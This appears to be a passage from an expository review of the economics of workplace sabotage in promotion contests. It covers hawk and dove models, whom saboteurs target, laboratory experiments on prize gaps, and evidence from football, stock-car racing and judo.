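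Firms with wide gaps lose able people too. When Jeffrey Immelt succeeded Jack Welch as chief executive of General Electric in 2001, his base pay rose from $1 million to $2.75 million. According to Lazear and Shaw, the contest had largely come down to three men, and the two who lost, Bob Nardelli and Jim McNerney, left for Home Depot and 3M. They could probably have found other companies to run no matter what General Electric paid them, so the case is weak evidence of how many people a narrower gap would have kept.

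Able workers also have more to lose from sabotage than the two-worker example suggests, because both workers in that example suffer equally. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that in contests with three or more people, rivals often concentrate their sabotage on the strongest contestant, who may then decide not to enter. Where that happens, a narrower gap could help a firm attract the best workers, even though it lowers the prize, which they are the most likely to win.

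## Aggressive and cooperative workers: who sabotages, whom they target and whom to separate

Every worker in the examples so far has found sabotage equally hard. The industrial politics in the title of Lazear's paper arises because people differ in this. He called workers who find sabotage easy hawks and workers who find it hard doves. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi assume that doves suffer more mentally when they harm a colleague. A hawk sabotages colleagues only to win the prize, not out of spite.

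A firm that pays by rank has to decide which workers to rank against each other. Lazear's argument for compressing pay applies within each comparison group, so a firm that can choose the groups can also set a separate prize gap for each. He suggested that "it may be important to sort workers in different groups depending on their personality" (quoted in Teyssier, 2010, *Optimal Group Incentives with Social Preferences and Self-Selection*).

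### One contest or two

Suppose hawks have k = 2 and doves have k = 9 in the earlier two-worker example. The formula for the best gap then gives the first two rows below. The third row shows one hawk competing against one dove.

| Contest | Best gap | Effort per worker | Sabotage | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk against hawk | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 each | 0.083 per hawk |
| Dove against dove | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.09 each | 0.356 per dove |
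| Hawk against dove | 1.06 | 0.53 | hawk 0.27, dove 0.06 | 0.369 for the two |

One hawk and one dove together yield 0.439 in separate contests, but at most 0.369 when they compete with each other. In the mixed contest the two do the same amount of honest work, but the hawk wins 60 percent of the time because he sabotages more. If the prize is a promotion, the firm will usually promote the hawk.

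Separating hawks from doves helps the firm only because it can then narrow the gap for hawks and widen it for doves. In this model, a company that separates them but keeps a single pay scale gains nothing, because at a given gap a hawk destroys the same amount whoever his rival is. Two separate contests that both had a gap of 1.06 would also yield 0.369. Real workplaces may differ, since a saboteur can often spoil more of a productive colleague's work than of an idle one's. Keeping hawks away from doves would then help even with a single pay scale.

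Tachibanaki and Takeuchi reach a more dramatic result: hawks and doves who compete with each other produce nothing, whatever the gap. They attribute this to the hawks' sabotage, but they also assume that doves find honest work easier by exactly the same factor by which hawks find sabotage easier. Their formulas imply that at any gap a pair of doves would produce as much as a pair of hawks destroys, so the total is zero whether or not the two types mix.

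### Why hawks don't stay among hawks

Hawks and doves don't sort themselves by type, just as Lazear and Rosen's workers wouldn't sort themselves by ability. Suppose again that each worker produces 1 unit by doing the basic job, and that competing firms pay out all their output in wages. A hawk among hawks then nets about 1.08 after the cost of effort and sabotage, and a dove among doves nets about 1.36.

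The doves' firm pays the winner 2.51 and the loser 0.91. A hawk who joins puts in 0.8 units of effort, like everyone else, but he commits 0.4 units of sabotage while his rival commits 0.09. He wins about 66 percent of the time and nets 1.48. The dove he competes with nets only 1.11, and the firm loses money because the pair produces 3.11 and is paid 3.42. A dove who joined the hawks' firm would net 1.06, so both types prefer to work with doves.

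The doves' firm could deter hawks by narrowing its pay gap, but it would have to cut the gap from 1.6 to about 0.2, and a dove there would net only 1.08. Doves would do better in a mixed workforce. If half the workers are hawks and the gap is 1.06, doves net 1.16 and hawks 1.21. A rival firm could draw the doves out of that mixed workforce with a gap of around 0.5, but the hawks would follow because they would otherwise have only each other to compete with.

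An entry fee fails too, because it would drive away the doves first. A dove would pay at most about 0.29 to avoid the hawks' firm, while a hawk would pay up to 0.40 to get into the doves' firm. A deposit that workers forfeit if caught sabotaging is more promising, because a hawk in the doves' firm commits four and a half times as much sabotage as a dove. But the firm would have to detect sabotage, and a firm that could do that reliably would have less need to separate hawks from doves.

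Otherwise the firm has to identify hawks before it hires them or assigns them to a contest. Even if its test misclassifies a quarter of each type, separation still beats mixing when the firm adjusts the two gaps to allow for the errors, though the advantage falls from 0.070 to 0.017. Deception is the larger problem. A hawk gains 0.40 by passing for a dove, so he will claim in an interview to value teamwork. His colleagues know more about him, but if they compete with him, they can use their answers to sabotage him.

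In Teyssier's model, by contrast, workers do sort themselves. Some are selfish, and others dislike inequality between themselves and their partner, particularly when they earn less. Initially identical firms compete for both kinds by offering different ways to divide a pair's joint output. Selfish workers choose a competitive contract, and workers who dislike inequality enough choose to share the revenue equally. They sort because the two groups want different contracts, whereas hawks and doves both want dovish rivals. But the sorting lasts only if workers in the sharing firm limit how much they cooperate, because otherwise selfish workers would join to benefit from their effort.

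### Hawks in Japanese firms

Firms that can't separate hawks can still compress pay more where hawks are common. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,861 white-collar employees, from ordinary staff to directors, at large Japanese companies in five industries: electricity, electric power, cars, chemicals and department stores. Each employee rated six statements on a five-point scale. The economists turned the answers into a score using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weights that best separate two groups.

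Agreeing that cooperation is important lowered a person's hawkishness score, while agreeing with any of the other five statements raised it. These included the views that wider pay differences need to be justified by better performance and that the firm should settle promotion prospects early in a career. The expectation of rising to a considerably higher position had by far the largest weight, 0.68. None of the statements mentioned obstructing a colleague. A dove who expects a promotion because he is good at his job would therefore look hawkish, so the score probably measures ambition more than willingness to sabotage. Discriminant analysis also requires some people whose group is already known, but Tachibanaki and Takeuchi don't explain how they first decided who was a hawk.

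Men, younger employees and better-paid employees scored as more hawkish. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi suggest that hawks may earn more because they win their contests. The link with pay could equally reflect successful people expecting more success. Age, pay, sex and industry together explained only 16 percent of the variation in scores.

Tachibanaki and Takeuchi then compared the share of hawks in each industry with how widely pay varied, measured by the standard deviation of wages divided by the mean. If firms compress pay where hawks are more common, the correlation should be negative. It was −0.51 for employees aged 30 to 39 and −0.57 for those aged 35 to 44, but 0.71 for those aged 40 to 49 and 0.29 for the whole range from 30 to 49. They concluded that large Japanese firms keep pay differences small among younger employees to limit sabotage.

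Five industries are too few to support that conclusion. With five data points, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.88 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and none of these is. The two negative correlations also overlap, because both include people aged 35 to 39. Without chemicals, the correlation for the youngest group shrinks from about −0.5 to about −0.2. Hawks can't make up 47 percent of electric-power employees aged 30 to 49 if they make up only 44 percent of those in their thirties and 33 percent of those in their forties, so at least one published figure must be wrong. The survey also didn't record sabotage, so even a strong negative correlation wouldn't show why the firms had compressed pay.

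### Why the strongest rival is the usual target

In a contest with three or more people, a saboteur has to choose whom to target. Chen found that more able people are attacked more in promotion contests, and Münster (2007) showed why colleagues who know each other well would sabotage the most dangerous rival.

A contestant must beat every rival to win. Suppose he has two rivals, with a 30 percent chance of beating the strong one and a 60 percent chance of beating the weak one. If the two outcomes are independent, he has an 18 percent chance of winning. Sabotage that adds five percentage points to his chance of beating the strong rival raises his chance of winning to 21 percent. The same improvement against the weak rival raises it only to 19.5 percent, because it helps only when he also beats the strong rival, which happens 30 percent of the time.

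Sabotage therefore narrows the differences in people's chances of winning. It can remove them altogether in the simplest version of Münster's model, where each unit of sabotage destroys one unit of output and the cost of sabotage depends only on the total a person commits. If one rival still had a better chance than another, a saboteur could improve his own odds by shifting some of his attacks from the weaker rival to the stronger, without committing more sabotage in total. Saboteurs keep shifting their attacks until everyone has the same chance.

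This example uses Münster's cost functions and has two strong workers and a weak one, whose costs of effort and sabotage are twice theirs. The winner gets 3 and the losers get nothing. When all three are level, an extra 0.1 units of output raises a worker's chance of winning by about 3.3 percentage points.

| | Each strong worker | Weak worker |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sabotage committed | 0.50 | 0.25 |
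| Sabotage suffered | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Output | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Chance of winning | 33% | 33% |
| Cost of effort and sabotage | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Expected payoff | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The strong workers do twice as much honest work but win no more often. Most of the sabotage against them comes from each other. With two strong workers and one weak one, all three can remain equally likely to win until the weak one's costs are two and a half times those of the others. Beyond that, nobody sabotages the weak worker, and the strong workers keep some of their advantage.

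This account fits psychological studies Münster cites, in which victims of workplace bullying were more conscientious and achievement-oriented than their colleagues. Other studies he cites describe victims as unassertive and bad at handling conflict. He covers these with a second version of the model, in which some people are easier to harm, such as a new employee who depends on colleagues for information. In this version, people who are easier to harm suffer more sabotage than others who perform equally well, and win less often.

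The strongest contestant isn't always the main target. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in a contest with several rounds, people may attack weak rivals early on to eliminate them. When two teams compete, a team can gain by concentrating its sabotage on the other side's weakest member, if each member's work depends on the others'. In *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, Amegashie and Runkel (2005) study an elimination contest where only the ablest contestant commits sabotage, for some mixes of ability. He can gain by interfering in the other semi-final so that he meets a weaker opponent in the final. Laboratory experiments, however, mostly find that leaders suffer the most sabotage.

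### When the ablest stay away

In the three-worker illustration, suppose each worker could get 0.5 by doing something else. The weak worker would enter the contest, but the strong ones would not. A firm that uses the contest to find its best people could then have only its weakest to choose from. Paying everyone 0.125 to take part would keep the strong workers in, but the firm would also be paying the weak worker, who would have competed without it.

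In Münster's model, the ablest workers may withdraw, depending on how steeply the cost of effort rises. In the illustration, a strong worker's advantage leads him to work so much more that his total cost exceeds the weak worker's. If the cost of extra effort rises steeply enough, he works only a little more than the others, keeps most of the benefit of his ability and comes out ahead. A firm should therefore worry most about withdrawal where strong workers respond to a prize by working much harder.

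Those who stay have less reason to improve, since getting better at the job makes them more attractive targets. In contests with several rounds, they may also hold back at the start to avoid being seen in the lead. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model in which contestants who find being sabotaged painful help their rivals early on or even sabotage themselves.

### Keeping rivals apart

A firm that can't tell aggressive workers from cooperative ones can still make sabotage harder by choosing who competes with whom. Münster reports Lazear's suggestion that firms design promotion tracks so that people competing for a job don't work together. A branch manager who competes with managers in other cities has few chances to withhold information from them or spread rumours about them. Münster adds that separating rivals also improves the choice of whom to promote, because people who don't know their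 rivals well can't single out the strongest for sabotage.

Chen (2005), in *External recruitment as an incentive device*, argues that hiring from outside similarly lowers the return to sabotage relative to honest work, because undermining a colleague doesn't help anyone beat an outside candidate.

Rivals who work far apart share less of their luck, which is a disadvantage of separating them. In the earlier example with a large common shock, the difference in luck between two workers had a variance of 200. If they work in two offices with unrelated shocks, the variance rises to 800. The standard deviation doubles, so the firm needs twice the prize gap to get the same effort. Workers who care only about average income wouldn't mind the larger gap, but those who dislike risk would want higher average pay to accept it.

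## Laboratory tests of the prize gap

Researchers can't easily check in workplaces whether a wider prize gap leads to more sabotage, because saboteurs hide what they do. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the gap, the amount of luck and the cost of each activity, and then record every act. Given those settings, theory predicts how much sabotage each gap should produce, so an experiment can test the size of the effect as well as its direction. The drawback is that the contestants are usually students playing for small sums.

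Chowdhury and Gürtler list nine laboratory papers from 2004 to 2011, including one by Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), as confirming that people sabotage their rivals in contests. The experiments differ in how directly they test the narrower question of how much the prize gap affects sabotage.

### Changing the gap while holding total pay fixed

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) ran the most direct test, reported in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, the working-paper version of a 2011 article. They put 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt into groups of one employer and three workers, which stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round the employer could offer total pay of 300 or 600 Talers (200 Talers to the euro) and a prize gap of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 Talers. The worker with the highest output received the winner's prize, and the other two received the loser's prize.

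Each worker chose a number for effort and a number for sabotage. Effort of e cost e²/70 Talers and sabotage of s cost s²/20 Talers. Each unit of sabotage lowered both rivals' output by one unit, and luck moved each worker's output by up to 60 units in either direction. In equilibrium, one more unit of either activity raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120, which is worth 0.8 Talers when the prize gap is 96 Talers. A self-interested worker therefore raises effort to 28 units and sabotage to 8 units, where the marginal costs, 2e/70 and 2s/20, both equal 0.8 Talers.

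The next table shows how much each activity rose at each prize gap, compared with flat pay, with predictions in parentheses. The figures combine three versions of the experiment, with statistical adjustments for the differences between them.

| Prize gap | Rise in effort | Rise in sabotage | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 7.1 (14) | 4.4 (4) | −1.5 (6) |
| 96 | 13.4 (28) | 5.3 (8) | 2.8 (12) |
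| 144 | 17.6 (42) | 6.4 (12) | 4.9 (18) |
| 192 | 20.9 (56) | 8.2 (16) | 4.7 (24) |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, though by less than Lazear's model predicts, and output hardly changed. At the largest gap, each worker put in 20.9 more units of effort than under flat pay but lost about 16.3 more units to sabotage by two rivals. Sabotage therefore cancelled nearly 80 percent of the extra effort, compared with the 57 percent the model predicts.

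More than half of the rise in sabotage had already appeared at the smallest gap, so these employers would have had to drop the contest to get rid of most of it. Cutting the gap from 192 to 48 would remove about two-thirds of the additional effort but less than half of the additional sabotage. This is close to the square-root pattern in the earlier illustration, where compression helped least.

Dropping the prize gap would have cost employers less than the theory implies. In theory, self-interested workers make no effort on flat pay. But in the version with neutral instructions, workers on flat pay averaged 24.9 units of effort and 13.6 of output, compared with 37.9 and 16.0 in tournaments. Each unit of output was worth 3 Talers to the employer, so tournaments raised the value of output by about 7 Talers per worker. At these average levels, the extra effort and sabotage cost each worker about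 16 Talers. Employers and workers together did better under flat pay because people worked fairly hard without a prize.

### Calling it sabotage, and letting people talk

Workers on flat pay also sabotaged each other, though they had no money to gain from it. They averaged 5.7 units of sabotage under neutral instructions, which avoided loaded terms and had players choose "two numbers A and B". In another version, the instructions described the game in terms of an employer, employees, work and sabotage. In a third, the wording was neutral but all four players could send text messages to the whole group.

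| | Neutral wording | "Sabotage" named | Group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage under flat pay | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Sabotage in tournaments | 11.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Sabotage overall | 9.5 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Output overall | 15.4 | 20.8 | 34.7 |
| Rounds with flat pay | 29% | 29% | 60% |

Naming the activity reduced sabotage mainly where sabotage earned nothing. Under flat pay it fell by more than half, although with so few groups the drop is only weakly significant. In tournaments it fell by a tenth, which could easily be chance. Some of the sabotage under neutral wording may have come from people who hadn't thought of the second number as harming anyone. Others may have been retaliating, since each group stayed together for 30 rounds and saw everyone's output after each round. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest that the wording effect explains why corporate codes of conduct devote so much space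 to warning against uncooperative behaviour. Judging by their results, such codes will probably do little where a prize is at stake.

Chat had a larger effect, partly because it changed the contract. Groups used it to agree on high flat pay in return for hard work and little sabotage, and employers offered high flat pay in almost half of all rounds. Employers and workers both earned more as a result. Workers did not stop working when they stopped competing, which was the danger Dye had warned of. The employer could read every message, so workers could not privately agree to slack off. The gains also depended on the group having more rounds to play together. In the last round, chat no longer raised effort or reduced sabotage.

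### Employers who choose the gap themselves

In another version of the experiment, workers could not sabotage each other. Employers then chose a tournament in about 85 percent of cases, most often with the largest prize gap and the low pay total. When sabotage was possible and the wording was neutral, employers chose a tournament in 59 percent of cases. The students playing employers therefore chose competitive pay less often when workers could sabotage each other, even though no one had explained Lazear's argument to them.

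Falk, Fehr and Huffman (2008) found the same thing in *The Power and Limits of Tournament Incentives*. As Harbring and Irlenbusch describe the experiment, each of two workers could either destroy all of the other's output or leave it alone. Workers sabotaged less often when the prize gap was small, and employers chose smaller gaps when sabotage was possible. A modest cut in the gap can sometimes stop this all-or-nothing kind of sabotage. But because workers couldn't do partial damage, the experiment shows only how the gap affects the frequency of sabotage, not its severity.

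Workers may also react to the employer's choice of prizes. In *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection*, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2005) studied workers who dealt with an employer repeatedly, and found that competition with one another was only part of what guided their behaviour. In experiments of this kind, sabotage reduces the employer's earnings as well as the rival's output, so workers can use it to retaliate against a stingy employer. This report defines such retaliation as punishment rather than sabotage, although it does the same damage.

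If workers do retaliate, how an employer narrows the gap matters. Cutting the winner's prize gives workers less to compete for but may also anger them. Raising the loser's prize avoids that anger but costs more.

The later experiment showed little sign of such retaliation. In one version, Harbring and Irlenbusch fixed total pay at 300 Talers, so that workers couldn't blame the employer for it. If low pay had provoked sabotage in the main experiment, workers should have sabotaged less in this version, but they found no significant difference. With only 12 groups in this version, they could have missed a modest effect. When total pay was 600 Talers instead of 300, workers put in about 9 more units of effort but sabotaged just as much. Working harder repaid a generous employer and improved a worker's own chance of winning, whereas giving up sabotage would have repaid the employer but reduced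 that chance.

### Envelopes and office politics

In all these experiments, "effort" was a number a student picked. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) used real work and a subtler kind of sabotage. The figures here are from the working paper rather than the version published in 2010.

The economists had 160 students prepare letters to candidates for a job in an economics department. For 30 minutes, each student filled in names and addresses on a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter inside. Each letter took 60 to 90 seconds. The students worked in rooms of eight. Afterwards, each student counted the envelopes in every other student's box and rated the quality of one, picked at random, from 0 to 1. One of the experimenters, acting as supervisor, did the same. To check whether these reports were honest, the economists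 also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who counted all the envelopes and judged whether the post office could deliver them.

Pay depended on the number of envelopes multiplied by their quality. There were four sets of rules, with 40 students under each:

- Under the piece rate, a student earned $1 for each quality-adjusted envelope, and only the supervisor's assessment counted.
- Under the tournament, the student with the highest quality-adjusted output received a further $25. Again only the supervisor's assessment counted.
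- Under the tournament with sabotage, the same $25 was on offer, but pay and rank depended on the average assessment by the supervisor and the seven other students.
- Under the piece rate with sabotage, the other students' assessments counted but there was no bonus.

When a bonus was at stake and peer reports counted, a student who cared only about money would report that everyone else had produced nothing. Lying carried no financial penalty, so only a student's conscience discouraged it.

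The two piece-rate groups behaved alike, and the economists combined them.

| | Envelopes per student | Quality-adjusted, by the letter carrier | Quality-adjusted, by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament with sabotage | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output by about one envelope when only the supervisor's view counted. When peer reports also counted, students finished about two and a half fewer envelopes than in the ordinary tournament, and fewer than under the piece rate alone. Students did not tamper with each other's envelopes, so the whole loss came from students working less or with less care. Models in which sabotage destroys finished output omit this loss of effort and care.

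Outright lies were uncommon. Of roughly 280 peer reports in the tournament with sabotage, 22 put a student's output below five envelopes, including 9 that put it at zero. Most of the damage came from marking down quality, which is easier to justify to oneself. Students rated the work of an equally productive rival about 0.19 lower than the letter carrier did. They undercounted mainly the output of rivals who had produced more than they had. The economists estimated that a student who was four envelopes ahead of his assessor got credit for a lead of three. This fits the theory that saboteurs target the strongest rival.

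Students also underrated each other in the ordinary tournament, where peer reports affected nobody's pay. The shortfall was almost one quality-adjusted envelope, compared with two when the reports affected pay. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that an emotional response to competition accounts for 47 percent of the sabotage and calculation for the rest. That split assumes that the two effects add up, and the shortfall in the ordinary tournament is only weakly significant. Still, the result suggests that ranking people can turn them against each other even when a hostile act brings no advantage.

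The economists attribute the fall in output to students expecting others to misreport their work. Only 60 percent of students in the tournament with sabotage said they had expected others to report their output correctly, compared with 88 percent across the whole experiment. Students who had expected honest reports produced 4.7 more quality-adjusted envelopes than those who hadn't. When the economists controlled for this expectation, the effect of the tournament with sabotage disappeared.

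The fall in output is better established than the explanation. The percentages imply that about 18 students in the whole experiment expected false reports, about 16 of them in the tournament with sabotage. The explanation therefore rests largely on a comparison between those 16 and the other 24 students under the same rules. Students were also asked about their expectations at the end of the session, so some who had done sloppy work may have said they had expected unfair treatment as an excuse. The work of those who reported expecting false reports did differ mainly in being sloppier. Fear of sabotage is still a plausible reason for working less, since a student who expects others to deny him credit has less to gain from another envelope.

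This experiment tested only two prize gaps, zero and $25, so it can show the effect of abolishing the prize but not of halving it. Where peer reports counted, abolishing the prize would have raised quality-adjusted output from 9.6 envelopes to about 11.1. Students on the piece rate still earned a dollar for each good envelope, so they had a reason to work without the contest. An employer who removed the prize and put nothing in its place might not do as well.

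### Sabotage for rank alone

If people sabotage each other only for money, flat pay should stop them. Charness, Masclet and Villeval tested this in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2013, published in 2014) with 585 students in Rennes and Lyon. All students received the equivalent of one euro per period for ten periods, regardless of how much they did. The task was to decode numbers into letters for two minutes. It was dull, so the experimenters left magazines in the cubicles for anyone who preferred to read. The students worked in groups of three, with new partners each period.

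In the simplest version, students learned only their own score. In the ranking version, they also saw their partners' scores and their own rank, and later partners could see how often each person had come first or last. In the sabotage version, a student could also pay five cents per unit to lower a partner's score after the work was done. The victim lost no money and didn't find out who had done it. A fourth version let students cheat without sabotage, by buying extra units for themselves.

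| | Output before any changes | Output after changes |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Ranking | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Ranking, with sabotage possible | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| Ranking, with extra units for sale | 28.1 | 29.0 |

Showing people their rank raised output by about a quarter, though rank had no effect on pay. Some students also gave up part of their pay to lower others' rank. On average they destroyed only about 0.4 units per person per period, less than 2 percent of output. The larger loss again came from people working less. Output before any sabotage was 3.3 units lower when sabotage was possible than with ranking alone. Almost everyone did some work with ranking alone, but students did none in 8 percent of cases when they could sabotage each other.

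Charness and colleagues believe that some people refused to work in a hostile environment. They point out that students who never sabotaged anyone produced less than those who did, even in periods when nobody attacked them. But people who don't care about rank have little reason to sabotage or to work hard for flat pay, so these students might have produced less even without a hostile environment. The difference between the versions of the experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing saboteurs with others.

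Students bought themselves about twice as many units as they destroyed of their rivals'. This makes sense because they competed in groups of three, so sabotaging one rival didn't help against the other. Students were less likely to sabotage people from their own school, although they were more likely to inflate their own scores when competing against them.

These results rule out the claim that compression entirely removes the motive for sabotage. An employer can remove the monetary part of the motive, but people who value rank for its own sake will still have a reason to sabotage. In the model, if coming first is worth V to a worker in addition to the money, he behaves as if the prize gap were Δ + V, so flat pay still leaves a gap of V.

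Compression can still be useful. A desire for rank drives effort as well as sabotage, so an employer whose workers care about rank needs less money to motivate them. In the earlier two-worker example, the best pay gap falls from 1.2 to 0.9 if rank alone is worth 0.3 to each worker. Only when rank is worth more than 1.2 does even flat pay leave too much competition, and the employer would then do better to keep the rankings private. The students in Rennes and Lyon seem to have been well short of that point. Even with sabotage, their average output stayed about two units above the level without rankings, though Charness and colleagues regard the benefit of ranking as almost entirely lost.

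Nobody in that experiment competed for money, so it can't show how strongly people want rank compared with a cash prize. The low level of sabotage might mean that most people care little about rank, or that they care about it but dislike harming others to get it.

### The gap or the top prize?

If sabotage rises when an employer raises the winner's prize, workers could be responding to the wider gap between prizes or just to the larger top prize. Compressing pay by raising the loser's prize will reduce sabotage only if workers are responding to the gap.

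Several experiments don't separate the effect of the prize gap from the effect of total pay. In the envelope experiment, the $25 bonus raised the gap, the top prize and total pay together. In their studies before *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch raised the winner's prize without holding total pay constant, and they acknowledge that either the wider gap or the higher total pay could have caused the increase in sabotage.

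They designed the later experiment to fix this. One contract paid the winner 228 Talers and each loser 36, a gap of 192. Another paid the winner 232 and each loser 184, a gap of 48. The top prizes are nearly equal, so any large difference in sabotage should come from the losers' pay. Estimated sabotage exceeded its level under low flat pay by 8.2 units with the wide gap and 4.9 units with the narrow one. Raising both prizes by 100 Talers while keeping the gap the same changed sabotage by only about half a unit, well within the margin of error.

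So the prize gap, rather than the size of the top prize, mattered in this experiment. Effort held up surprisingly well when the losers' pay rose. It was 16.1 units above the flat-pay level in the narrow contract, compared with 20.9 in the wide one, and output was slightly higher in the narrow contract because workers destroyed less of it. But the employer paid 90 Talers more in wages for about 15 Talers' worth of additional output, so an employer looking after his own earnings would not have raised the losers' pay.

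The main weakness is that the student employers chose the contracts. A group on good terms might have settled on flat pay and also refrained from sabotage, which would make the effect of the gap look too large. An employer who saw a lot of sabotage might instead have narrowed the gap in response, making the effect look too small. Assigning the contracts at random would remove both biases. Later papers that cite Chowdhury and Gürtler study related questions, including how uncertainty and beliefs bear on gender differences in sabotage (Dato and Nieken, 2020) and how affirmative action affects effort and sabotage (Chowdhury, Danilov and Kocher, 2023).

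The stakes were also very small, with the widest gap worth just under one euro a round. That is enough to show which way people respond to a prize, but it gives little idea of how they would behave when competing for a promotion that could triple their salary.

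## Evidence from sport and workplaces

Economists have often used sport to test Lazear's theory outside the laboratory, because professional athletes compete for much larger prizes than the students in these experiments and referees record their fouls. Workplaces are closer to what he had in mind, but there is less evidence from them, and it is less direct.

### Three points for a win

Football leagues used to award two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a defeat. England raised the reward for a win to three points in 1981 to encourage attacking play, and other countries later did the same. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful*, used the change in Spain to study how teams respond to stronger incentives. They compared how teams' behaviour changed in the league with how the same teams' behaviour changed in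 a competition where the incentives had stayed the same. Anything that affected Spanish football as a whole, such as stricter refereeing, should have shown up in both.

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams attacked more under the new rule but also committed substantially more sabotage, with no net change in scoring. Once ahead, teams played more conservatively. In *The effect of incentives on sabotage*, del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons (2010) found that after the change, Spanish football teams that were ahead were more likely to commit fouls serious enough for the referee to send a player off.

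Raising the reward for a win from two points to three made a draw worth less relative to a win, but it did not widen the effective gap between winning and losing. A league table depends only on how the teams' points compare, so multiplying the points for every result by the same number does not change the ranking. The old system of two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss is therefore equivalent to three, one and a half and none. On that scale, the reform left a win at 3 points and cut a draw from 1.5 points to 1.

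A team that is one goal ahead near the end now loses 2 points if it concedes, up from 1.5, so it has a third more to gain from stopping its opponent. A level team now gains 2 points by scoring and loses 1 by conceding, whereas it used to gain or lose 1.5, so it has more reason to attack and less reason to obstruct. This matches what happened in Spain, including the dismissals among leading teams. The Spanish evidence therefore supports Lazear's mechanism, in which people sabotage a rival more when they would lose more from the rival's success. It doesn't show what happens when the whole gap between winner and loser widens.

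The effect may be stronger where each match counts for more. A 2010 press release about the work of del Corral and his colleagues, *Points system used in football matches encourages dirty play*, contrasts the league with the World Cup. One match is less than 3 percent of a 38-match league season but a third of a team's first-round matches at a World Cup. Extending the finding to the World Cup is an extrapolation, since their data came only from the league.

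### Whether a foul is sabotage

When a defender deliberately pulls down a striker who is about to score, the foul fits the definition of sabotage well, because it lowers the other side's output to protect his own side's result. If he is sent off, as Dobson and Goddard explain in *Games of Two Halves*, his team plays a man short for the rest of the match and he misses later matches through suspension. Other fouls are mistimed tackles by players trying to win the ball. These become more common when teams try harder or defend in greater numbers, even if nobody means to break a rule, so counting red cards can't separate them from sabotage.

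Defending within the rules is also hard to classify. It takes effort and lowers the opponent's output, so an extra defender counts as a saboteur if the definition is read literally. But defending is part of the game, whereas hardly anyone in an office is employed to stop colleagues from working. Fouls are therefore a better guide than line-ups to how a wider pay gap might affect behaviour in a firm.

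Football players also compete in teams, unlike workers competing individually for a promotion. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) point out in *Sabotage in tournaments: Evidence from a natural experiment* that a foul may help the whole team while hurting the player who commits it. A player may then commit fewer fouls than would be best for his team, so evidence from football could understate how readily people sabotage when they keep the whole benefit.

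### Bigger prizes and more crashes

In motor racing, prize money varies from race to race. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. They measured the prize gap as the difference between the average winnings of the top 20 finishers and those of the other drivers. The gap averaged about $11,400 and ranged from roughly $8,000 to $22,000.

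Drivers cannot all finish higher at once, so Becker and Huselid combined each driver's finishing position with the speed of the race. Performance on this measure improved as the prize gap widened, but almost entirely at gaps below the average. Above the average, a wider gap made no noticeable difference, perhaps because the cars and drivers were already close to their limits.

To see whether big prizes made driving more dangerous, they counted caution laps, which drivers complete at reduced speed, without overtaking, while crews clear the track. They found no relationship over the full range of prizes. In races with a prize gap above about $14,200, each additional $1,000 was associated with about 4.5 more caution laps, an increase of more than 10 percent, while in races with a smaller gap it was associated with about 5.5 fewer.

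This would fit a threshold beyond which a larger prize only adds harm, but the evidence for it is very weak. All but three of the races had gaps between $8,000 and $13,000, so the rise in caution laps comes from three races at most. The effect also shrinks considerably when Becker and Huselid add Daytona, the season's richest race, which they had left out.

Even a solid result would concern recklessness rather than sabotage. A driver who takes a corner too fast is trying to improve his own position. He endangers his rivals, but he would take the same risk if only his own car could be damaged. Chowdhury and Gürtler similarly distinguish sabotage, which needs a victim, from risk-taking, which may affect nobody else.

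The distinction affects what an organiser should do. Narrowing the prize gap could reduce both kinds of harm, because both are ways of trying to win. Keeping rivals apart or hiding who is in the lead would work only against sabotage, since neither would stop a driver from overestimating how fast he can take a corner.

### When sabotage gets cheaper

The football and racing studies concern what a contestant stands to win, while a 2009 change in the rules of judo reduced the penalty for a first act of sabotage. Judo referees give a penalty called a shido for minor offences, such as bending back an opponent's finger to break his grip, leaving the contest area or defending excessively. Until the end of 2008, a fighter's first shido gave his opponent a koka, the lowest score. The International Judo Federation then abolished the koka, so a first shido became only a warning. A second or third shido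 still gave the opponent the same higher scores, and a fourth still lost the fight.

Balafoutas and colleagues compared all 1,422 fights at the world championships of 2007 and 2009.

| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no penalty | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with two or more | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Average penalties per fighter | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Average time to first penalty, where there was one | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
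| Fights decided by a penalty | 10.6% | 17.3% |

Penalties doubled and came earlier. They had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so the jump did not continue an existing trend. Fighters also scored slightly less often by attacking, an average of 1.21 times per fight, down from 1.31. When spectators at a later tournament were asked whether they wanted to see as many penalties as possible, their average answer was 1.5 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

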